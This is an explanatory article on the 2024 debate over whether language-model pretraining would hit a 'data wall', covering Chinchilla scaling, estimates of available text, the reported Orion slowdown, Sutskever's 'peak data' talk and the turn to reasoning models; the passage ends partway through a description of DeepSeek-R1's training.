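# The 2024 "data wall" debate and the pretraining slowdown

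## Why models were expected to run out of text, and what Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024

The data wall debate, which peaked in 2024, was about whether AI progress would stall because the developers of language models had used up most of the public text that people have written. The "data wall" is the point at which a shortage of new text would stop larger training runs from producing much better models. Researchers, company leaders and journalists often conflated three independent claims: that text was running out, that larger training runs were yielding smaller gains, and that AI progress as a whole was slowing. The claim about text came first and is based on fairly simple arithmetic from 2022.

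Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and traditionally largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. A token is a piece of text that is, on average, a little shorter than an English word. The model after pretraining, before any further training, is called the base model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the developer uses to train the model. Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 1.95 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

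### The Chinchilla rule

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on D tokens of text takes C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations, so doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on with the same compute. Until 2022 most developers favoured larger models, following a 2020 result by Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

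Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate which split of a computing budget between model size and training text gives the lowest loss. All three methods found that model size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for every parameter. Researchers call this split compute-optimal training. The team tested it by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with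 Gopher's 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale, and none of their models went through its training text more than once. The ratio of 20 is also right only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects heavy use often trains a smaller model on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Researchers call this overtraining, and it uses up text faster.

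The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist spelled out the consequence that same year in "Chinchilla's wild implications", a post that TYPE III AUDIO later recorded among the readings for an AI safety course. "Data, not size, is the currently active constraint on language modeling performance," nostalgebraist wrote. The reasoning runs through a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their results:

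L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite text. With the published constants, Gopher's penalty is about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text, so making the model bigger could reduce its loss very little. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on only Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had about the same loss as Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, later disputed the published confidence intervals, so a comparison that close deserves little weight. The imbalance between model size and training text was still real. Developers had trained GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on about 300 billion tokens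 each.

The rule can also be used to estimate how much text a future model needs. Setting N = D/20 in C = 6ND gives D = √(20C/6). For a budget of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what outside estimates give for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, the optimum is about 8 trillion tokens and 400 billion parameters. With a hundred times that compute, the optimum is about 82 trillion tokens, which is only ten times as many because the need for text grows with the square root of compute.

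### What a second pass over the same text is worth

Whether 82 trillion tokens is out of reach depends partly on how much a model gains from seeing the same text again. Most large models before 2023 had trained for one epoch, which is a single full pass over the training data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured what further epochs add by training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total. Some experiments fixed the amount of unique text and varied model size and the number of epochs, while others fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was unique.

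Repeating training data a few times barely hurt performance. The team trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters on a single pass through 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. On 19 language tasks, repeating the data for up to about four passes also made no significant difference.

To describe what happens beyond that, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" amount of data:

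D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R\* is a constant fitted at about 15. The value of a repeated token decays exponentially, and at the sixteenth epoch it is still a bit over a third of the value of a fresh one. By this formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 times the unique text and sixteen epochs about 10.5 times. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the unique text.

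The formula overestimates the value of text repeated many times. In some runs with very many epochs, including one with 44, the loss began to rise midway through training, which the formula cannot represent. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) used smaller models and also found that a second epoch is nearly as good as fresh text. But they found that the average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after roughly four to ten epochs, compared with about 25 under the 2023 formula.

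### How much text there is

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he took his figure for the supply of text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held more than 100 trillion raw tokens, and relatively simple deduplication left about 30 trillion.

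The research institute Epoch AI based its estimate on the size of the whole indexed web. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) had first predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2024. They published a new version in June 2024 with a different method, starting from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. Assuming about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, they estimated that the index held around 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. Using experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, they then estimated that training on the same text repeatedly could increase the effective supply up to fivefold. Epoch AI summarizes the result as an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with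 a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The table below applies the 20-to-1 rule to these figures. The last column assumes that the largest training runs use about three times as much compute each year, starting from GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner used the same trend.

| Supply of text | Tokens | Compute at which one run uses it all | Multiple of 2×10²⁵ FLOP | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
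| Deduplicated Common Crawl, one epoch | 30 trillion | 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP | 14 | 2025 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 100 trillion | 3×10²⁷ FLOP | 150 | 2027 |
| Deduplicated Common Crawl, four epochs | 120 trillion | 4.3×10²⁷ FLOP | 220 | 2027 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 300 trillion | 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP | 1,350 | 2029 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1,000 trillion | 3×10²⁹ FLOP | 15,000 | 2031 |

So under the same assumptions about the models, the data wall arrives in 2025 or 2031 depending on the supply figure. Counting Common Crawl once put it about a year away as of mid-2024. Epoch AI's totals already include repetition, so its central estimate is best compared with Common Crawl counted over four epochs, and those two figures differ by a factor of 2.5.

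Epoch AI's published dates are slightly earlier than the table's because Villalobos and colleagues gave half the weight to a simple extrapolation of past dataset sizes, which had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Their median estimate is that a training run of about 5×10²⁸ FLOP will use the full stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining, which means using more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends, would exhaust the stock sooner. It would last until 2027 at five times the recommended ratio, and only until 2025 at a hundred times.

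The date moved from 2024 to 2028 for two reasons. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than curated books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised the effective supply by another factor of two to five. The old date still made headlines again in April 2024 through Stanford's AI Index, although the study's leader told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that companies would not face a shortage until at least the end of the decade.

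Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the numbers since. In May 2026, Villalobos and colleagues' project page still gave 300 trillion tokens and the years 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, adds only the judgement that finding data for 2030 training runs may be hard, but that synthetic data (text that models write or rewrite) together with images and video should make it possible.

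Villalobos and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that developers would probably get past the shortage of text through synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning. Even without these, developers could keep enlarging models while training them on the same text. Epoch AI estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before levelling off. By contrast, Fortune's (2024) report on the study emphasized a "bottleneck" that could hurt OpenAI in the near future.

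### Aschenbrenner's data-wall passage

Aschenbrenner's chapter is mainly a forecast of very fast progress. He extrapolated growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, added expected gains from changes such as letting models reason longer before they answer, and called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. He presented the data wall as the main reason this extrapolation might fail.

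Aschenbrenner began by comparing the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models with the 30 trillion in deduplicated Common Crawl. He concluded that Llama 3 was "already using basically all the data", although by his own figures it used about half. There was less specialised material, with public code on GitHub amounting to a few trillion tokens at most. He wrote that repeating data would help only so far, since academic work had found that after 16 epochs "returns diminish extremely fast to nil".

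The last two words go beyond the evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that returns diminish extremely fast beyond about 16 epochs, and elsewhere that the value of extra compute *eventually* decays to zero. Aschenbrenner merged the two statements. In their formula, a repeated token has lost somewhat under two thirds of its value by sixteen epochs, and the total gain can still rise from 10.5 times the unique text towards its ceiling of 16. The practical error is small, since nobody would plan a training run around that last stretch. But the first sixteen epochs matter a good deal, because applied to 30 trillion tokens they are worth about 315 trillion fresh ones, more than ten times the supply he had just described as nearly used up.

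Aschenbrenner argued that without something new, the existing approach would run out and "we'd plateau", however much companies invested. One reason he expected something new was that people inside the companies were confident. He quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had said on a podcast that data would probably not block progress because "there's just many different ways to do it".

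Another was an analogy with learning from a dense mathematics textbook. A language model in pretraining skims the book, spending the same brief effort on every word. A student reads a couple of pages slowly, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, tries the exercises, fails, gets feedback and tries again until the material makes sense. A student who could only skim would learn little too, and rereading might produce memorisation without understanding. Aschenbrenner took this as a sign that models could learn far more from the same text. He saw much of the work on synthetic data and on reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success) as attempts to give models the equivalent of the exercises. He added in a footnote that models could already learn well from a book included in their input. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned Kalamang, a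 language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar and a dictionary supplied this way. Developers lacked a way to turn that kind of learning into a lasting change in the model.

Aschenbrenner believed that solving the data shortage might even produce better models than unlimited web text would have. He argued that most web text is poor, so most training compute is wasted on it. He thought a model trained with GPT-4's compute budget entirely on excellent text, such as worked reasoning about hard scientific problems, could be much more capable.

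Aschenbrenner's precedent was AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. It first learned by imitating expert human games, then surpassed human level by playing millions of games against itself. Pretraining on human text corresponds to the imitation stage. Aschenbrenner thought the key research problem for getting past the data wall was finding an equivalent of self-play for language models.

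Aschenbrenner also expected the labs' approaches to diverge because the new methods were becoming trade secrets. While companies published their methods, they all did roughly the same thing, and newcomers could copy it. He thought one leading company might now get stuck while another broke through, and that open-source developers would find it much harder to compete.

Aschenbrenner's base case was that the labs would get past the data wall, though the phrase has made it easy to remember him as predicting a stall. He thought it "reasonable to guess that the labs will crack it", on the grounds that deep learning had broken through every supposed wall of the previous decade. But he also wrote that "there's a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter as much as the internet but no more, and he repeated the warning near the end of the chapter.

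### Objections from both directions

Within days, JustisMills (2024) attacked that optimism in *The Data Wall is Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong. JustisMills argued that AI companies might be hinting confidently because they had nearly solved the problem, or just as easily because they needed investors and customers to believe they had. Once one company projected confidence, its rivals would be under strong pressure to do the same. A commenter answered that a lab with a real solution would guard it closely, so outsiders should expect to hear only hints. That is fair, but the hints would sound the same whether or not a lab had a solution, so they remain uninformative. In 2023 Amodei had given a more useful estimate, which Villalobos and colleagues cite, of a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

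JustisMills also objected to the argument that the line on the graph has always gone up, because "one of the determinants of that line is running out". Defenders of extrapolation replied in the comments that everyone accepts diminishing returns at some point, that nobody knows where that point is, and that a straight line drawn in 2020 would have predicted 2024 rather well. They are right about the line, but unused text was still plentiful in those years, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what happens when the text is gone.

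The AlphaGo comparison also has a gap, and the critics had a stronger case here. The rules of Go determine whether a program has won, but a model that predicts human text has no such signal and may amplify its own quirks if it trains on its own output. JustisMills imagined a model that wrongly predicts that people often say "fiddle dee dee" for no reason. The phrase would then appear in its synthetic text, and the next model trained on that text would learn the mistake. Villalobos and colleagues had noted more precisely that synthetic data had shown promise in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer, but that it was unclear whether the benefit would carry over to ordinary language. One commenter on *The Data Wall is Important* suggested self-play in mathematics, with a proof-checking program to verify the results.

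Other readers thought the worry was overblown from the start. One pointed out that Common Crawl is far from the whole web and guessed that companies could find ten times as much text by crawling the web themselves, though another suspected that most of the extra text would be poor. A third argued that companies would run out of money before data if, by the square-root rule, ten times the text supports a hundred times the compute, and each text can be reused many times.

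*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* works this argument out, starting from 100 trillion tokens repeated for 20 epochs and arriving at a training run of about 1.6×10²⁹ FLOP. That is some 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, on hardware that would cost about $800 billion at 2025 prices. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, 20 epochs on a text are worth only about as much as fresh text 12 times its length, so such a run would be considerably less efficient than one on fresh text. With Aschenbrenner's 30 trillion tokens in place of 100 trillion, the same calculation still allows around 700 times GPT-4's compute.

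However, the post also found that models may need more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio comes from small experiments, and later ones by Meta and others suggest anything from 20 to 200 at the scale of current models. A higher ratio requires more text for the same compute. At 60 tokens per parameter, a run of 7×10²⁷ FLOP, which the post expected of the largest systems in late 2026, needs about 260 trillion tokens. Five epochs over a little more than 50 trillion unique tokens would cover it. That is well above the 30 trillion that Aschenbrenner counted, and at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of how much of the indexed web remains after quality filtering.

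## The reports of a slowdown and Sutskever's "peak data" talk, November 2024 to February 2025

By most of these estimates, developers in 2024 still had enough text for several more years of larger training runs. But that November, journalists began reporting that the newest and largest models were disappointing the companies that built them. The debate shifted from how much text was left to whether larger pretraining runs were still worth their cost.

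### Four reports in six weeks

Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, published the first report on 9 November. It covered Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as the successor to GPT-4, and relied on unnamed OpenAI employees and researchers, including some who had tested the model. According to the summary in TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), the testers found Orion better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was better with language but not reliably better at coding.

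The employees partly blamed a shortage of text. In a passage that Marketing AI Institute reprinted, they said developers had "largely squeezed as much out of that type of data as they can", referring to websites, books and other public sources. In response, OpenAI had set up a "Foundations Team" under the researcher Nick Ryder. It had also trained Orion partly on synthetic data from GPT-4 and from o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that one employee worried Orion might end up resembling those older models.

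Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which cited three unnamed sources for "delays and disappointing outcomes" at major labs trying to beat GPT-4. It did not tie the disappointment to a particular model. Hu and Tong listed hardware failures during long runs, power shortages and the exhaustion of easily accessible data as causes. The article also drew on a dozen scientists, researchers and investors, but they discussed the promise of test-time compute, which means letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

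Their most prominent source, Ilya Sutskever, spoke on the record. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had left the company in May 2024 and co-founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Hu and Tong paraphrased him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued", but the words they quoted directly were vaguer: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." A plateau would mean that extra compute brings almost no improvement, which is a stronger claim than the quotation supports.

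Bloomberg's article of 13 November, which TechCentral republished, had the most detail about individual models. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training for Orion in September and that the model had missed the company's targets. It did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on, partly because there was too little code to learn from. They considered it a smaller step up from OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. Three people said the next version of Google's Gemini was below internal expectations. Two people said Anthropic was having difficulties with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its Claude 3.5 family. One of them said it beat the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost.

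On 20 December, the Wall Street Journal published *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). Citing people close to the project, it reported that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each of which took months and cost around half a billion dollars in computing, and that both had fallen short of what its researchers hoped for. Microsoft had expected the model by mid-2024. TechSpot adds that the first run went more slowly than planned, which suggested that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time.

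OpenAI's researchers had concluded that the public internet did not contain enough varied, high-quality data, so the company was paying software engineers and mathematicians to write new code and solve problems while explaining their reasoning. The extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* include a calculation that a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. At that rate, they would need more than 5,000 years to write the estimated 13 trillion tokens GPT-4 was trained on, so commissioned text could improve the training data but not replace the web.

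### How large a step to expect

Bloomberg's comparison is harsher than The Information's because a model that falls short of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 has failed to match a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In both comparisons, the baseline for Orion had also risen, because OpenAI had kept improving its products since GPT-4.

The reports also differ on causes. All four mention a general shortage of good text, but only Bloomberg's sources linked a specific weakness, coding, to a specific lack of data. Bloomberg added that modest improvements might not justify the cost of building and running such models, which could be true even if pretraining worked as predicted. Reuters mentioned hardware failures and power shortages, which better explain why a model is late than why it is weak. It also put the cost of a large run at tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction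 of the Journal's figure.

The articles are decent evidence that people inside the labs were disappointed. The accounts of Orion agree on the main point, and Bloomberg had separate sources for each of three companies. But the four articles may not be independent confirmations, since several reporters could have talked to the same few people.

The scaling laws predict a much smaller gain from a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4 than from the step between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 used more than sixty times as much compute as GPT-3. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, and assuming that OpenAI split GPT-4's compute optimally between model size and training data, that step lowers the pretraining loss by about 0.17, while a further tenfold increase lowers it by only about 0.04. OpenAI had not disclosed Orion's compute, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had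 fallen short of the formula or only of people's hopes.

Orion's early progress probably added to those hopes. It had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, according to the anonymous staff cited in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter article on the reports. But loss falls fastest early in a run and then flattens, so matching GPT-4 early in training is a poor guide to the final result.

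### Denials, concessions and interests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded, "There is no wall." He had a strong interest in denying a slowdown. In October investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion, which the Journal attributed largely to his prediction that GPT-5 would be a "significant leap forward". Two weeks before the denial, he had told a Reddit user that OpenAI was prioritizing o1 and its successors because computing power was limited. In a follow-up for The Information, Efrati interpreted that priority as a consequence of slower progress in pretraining. Both explanations could be true, since a company with limited chips will use them where it expects the larger gain.

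Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more careful. In a podcast released on 11 November, he described scaling laws as observed patterns that were not guaranteed to hold. He said he would "bet in favour of them continuing", but was not certain, and that running out of data was one of the things that could derail progress. He also said around that time that Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off. This conflicts with what Bloomberg's source said about Claude 3.5 Opus, and Amodei repeatedly declined to say on the podcast when that model would be released.

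Other executives mostly changed the subject to new kinds of scaling. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for training, said in October that "a second scaling law" applied when a model answers, and that it was driving demand for his latest chips. Reuters printed this alongside its report, though Huang had said it before any of the stories appeared. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, told a company conference in November that scaling laws were empirical observations, and pointed to test-time compute as a new scaling law. Sundar Pichai of Google conceded more than the others, saying at a New York Times event in December that the low-hanging fruit was gone and progress would get harder, though he still expected a lot of it in 2025.

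Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took The Information's report as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Marcus had a public prediction to defend, just as Altman had OpenAI's valuation to protect. Marcus's reading also went further than the evidence supported. The sources had described disappointing pretraining runs, and several of the same reports described o1 as a promising way around them.

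### What happened to Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic had said in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus would arrive later that year. By October it had removed the promise from its website, which a spokesman called a marketing decision. On 11 December, the chip and data-centre analysts at SemiAnalysis gave a different explanation from Bloomberg's. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it had performed well, "scaling appropriately". They said Anthropic kept it in-house because it was worth more there, where it generated synthetic data and judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers during training, which made Sonnet much better without making it cost more to run.

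The analysts gave no source for this in the free part of the article. In January 2025 Amodei denied that a larger model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though his wording seems to fit the original June version better than the October update they had described. The story therefore remains a plausible claim by a well-connected firm that sells research to the industry.

Even if the analysts' account is true, it may not contradict Bloomberg's report. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* argues that the analysts came closer to confirming the press reports than to refuting them, because everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained the model and held it back. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had just found that some customers would pay $200 a month for its best version of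 o1. If Claude 3.5 Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price.

This is a good argument against a breakthrough but a weak one against normal scaling, because a model can improve exactly as the formula predicts and still be a bad product when a smaller one is nearly as good. According to the same newsletter, smaller models had been exceeding expectations all year, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, beat Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks.

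Patel and colleagues attacked "scaling deniers", but they also accepted parts of the argument for a data wall. They agreed that developers had used up sources such as textbooks, that most of the remaining text was of lower quality, and that data on the internet was growing more slowly than compute. Their case for continued progress rested on video, synthetic data and further training after pretraining. They also cited the companies' spending on data centres, though that spending shows only that executives believed in scaling.

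### Sutskever's talk

On 13 December 2024, Sutskever spoke in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He was accepting an award for a 2014 paper on neural networks for translation, and he discussed the past decade and what might come next. The transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, a post on a Chinese programming site, includes his short argument about data. He said that very large networks trained on very large datasets had driven all the recent progress. Compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, he argued, but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the world had reached "peak data", so pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end".

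He then said that the existing data would still let the field go quite far. The shortened transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead*, a blog post from early 2025, omits this remark, which changes the message considerably. Sutskever was predicting that pretraining would eventually end, but he didn't say when.

Sutskever's reasoning is sound as far as it goes: if pretraining needs compute and data to grow in proportion and only compute is growing, it cannot continue unchanged. But he gave no figure to support his premise that data has stopped growing, and taken literally it is false, because people add text to the web every day. A defensible version is that text grows more slowly than compute. Even then, the date of the shortage depends on quantities that Epoch AI had tried to estimate, and its median date was 2028. The comparison to fossil fuel is also misleading in one respect, because burning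 oil destroys it, while a developer can reuse text a few times with little drawback.

In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the data situation was "still quite good" and that there was "still lots to go". He did not explain why he later changed his mind.

Sutskever mostly listed what other people were saying would come next: agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), synthetic data, and test-time compute, as in o1. He did not rank them, and he said that working out what synthetic data even means was a big challenge. In a post that *Pre-Training-Is-Dead* reproduces, Shital Shah wrote that a model simply prompted for more text produces material close to what it has already seen, so the new text adds little information. Shah proposed using a lot of computation to produce each piece of synthetic text, training on the result, and repeating the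 process. On this view, test-time compute would produce new training data as well as better answers.

Sutskever himself offered an analogy from biology. He showed a graph of brain mass against body mass for mammals, on logarithmic axes. Most mammals fall along one line, and non-human primates follow roughly the same one. Hominids, the group of close human relatives that includes Neanderthals, follow a line with a different slope. Sutskever took this as a precedent for AI. In his view, evolution had found a different way to scale brains, and pretraining was only the first thing that AI researchers had worked out how to scale. The graph shows that more than one scaling relationship is possible. Sutskever said the field would "without doubt" work out what to do, but the graph gives no reason to think that a better relationship exists for neural networks, or that anyone will find it soon.

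Sutskever, the person quoted most often as evidence that pretraining was ending, did not think AI as a whole was stalling. He ended his talk by predicting superintelligent systems that reason, act as real agents and understand things from limited data, though he added that he was not saying how or when.

### Sutskever's position since

Nearly a year later, in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarised him as saying that more data, parameters and compute would still bring progress but would hardly repeat the leaps of the past decade. He now put more weight on another problem, that models generalise far worse than people do. His periods do not match what he had told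 Reuters, when he called the 2010s "the age of scaling", so it is best not to rely on them. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, called this sort of theorising "incredibly simplistic and fanciful" and cited the NeurIPS talk.

By July 2026 Sutskever was scaling again. SSI announced a deal with Nvidia that would give it about ten times as much computing power, and he said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits his 2024 remark about scaling the right thing. He also stood to gain from the argument, because a young company with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google benefits if investors believe that the established recipe is ending and that new ideas matter more. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI had raised more than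 $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper. But Sutskever had made his name by betting on scale, so his testimony against pretraining carries more weight than a lifelong sceptic's. In late August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might be close to its first product.

### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

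OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune that the company had intended it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement the name would imply. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, also reports that OpenAI's technical paper first said the model was "not a frontier model", and that the company deleted the line within hours. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, but outside experts guessed that it had 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

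Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, but warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". Marcus called it "a nothing burger". GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, significantly on some tests, especially of general knowledge, but only slightly on others, including multilingual problems. Many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. It also appeared to trail Anthropic's new Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

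GPT-4.5's price made this harder to accept, because OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much as for GPT-4o. OpenAI said at launch that it had not decided whether to keep offering the model to developers long term. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, and did so in July, less than five months after the release.

Much of what the anonymous sources had said in November proved accurate. The model came out early in 2025, as one of Bloomberg's sources had expected. It was expensive to run and stronger in language and knowledge than in code. The account of the two former employees also supports the reports that it had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations.

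The launch was much weaker evidence that text had run out or that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4o had benefited from many months of refinement, so the gap between it and GPT-4.5 understates what the larger pretraining run achieved. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 and R1 is no better as a test of pretraining, because those models had received extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, which was very effective for mathematics and code. A direct test would compare GPT-4.5's pretraining loss with the loss that scaling laws predict for the compute it used.

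Some of the trouble also seems to have been specific to OpenAI. SemiAnalysis' later article *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that OpenAI had kept GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all the company's gains over 18 months had come from training after pretraining. The article said OpenAI had since fixed its "pretraining problems". It also reported that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had made significant gains from larger pretraining runs over the same period, though a worldwide shortage of text should have held them back too.

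## Reasoning models and the turn to test-time compute, from September 2024 through 2025

OpenAI could keep improving its products on the same base model because reasoning models such as o1 gave it another way to use compute. Aschenbrenner had forecast this in June 2024, in the same chapter as his warning about the data wall, and called the opportunity a "test-time compute overhang".

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

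In Situational Awareness he treated each token a model writes as a word of internal monologue. He estimated that GPT-4 could keep a train of thought coherent for only a few hundred tokens. At 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes of human thinking. He converted longer stretches in the same way, assuming a 40-hour week:

| Tokens spent on one problem | Human equivalent | Increase over ChatGPT in mid-2024 |
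|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | none |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

Aschenbrenner guessed how much pretraining the extra thinking would be worth by using a result from the board game Hex. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex against themselves. The programs search through possible continuations before each move, so a weaker network can compensate by searching more. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in compute at play time without weakening play. Fifteenfold is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so four orders of magnitude more thinking would be worth 4/1.2 ≈ 3.3 orders of magnitude of pretraining. Aschenbrenner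 rounded this to three, "very roughly" the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner's estimate was conditional on language models behaving like Hex programs. That was a strong assumption because the language models of mid-2024 tended to lose coherence in long outputs. His guess about the remedy was better founded. He thought "a small amount of RL" might teach a model to plan, notice its errors and try other approaches.

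### How a model learns from checked answers

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without publishing its method. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI combined reinforcement learning (RL) on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The simpler of the two models the paper describes, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL with verifiable rewards, with no fine-tuning on human-written solutions in between.

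DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At each training step it drew 32 problems and had the model write 16 answers to each, reasoning before giving a final result in a fixed format. A program compared the result with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format.

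The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group. If r₁ to r_G are the rewards for G answers to the same problem, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

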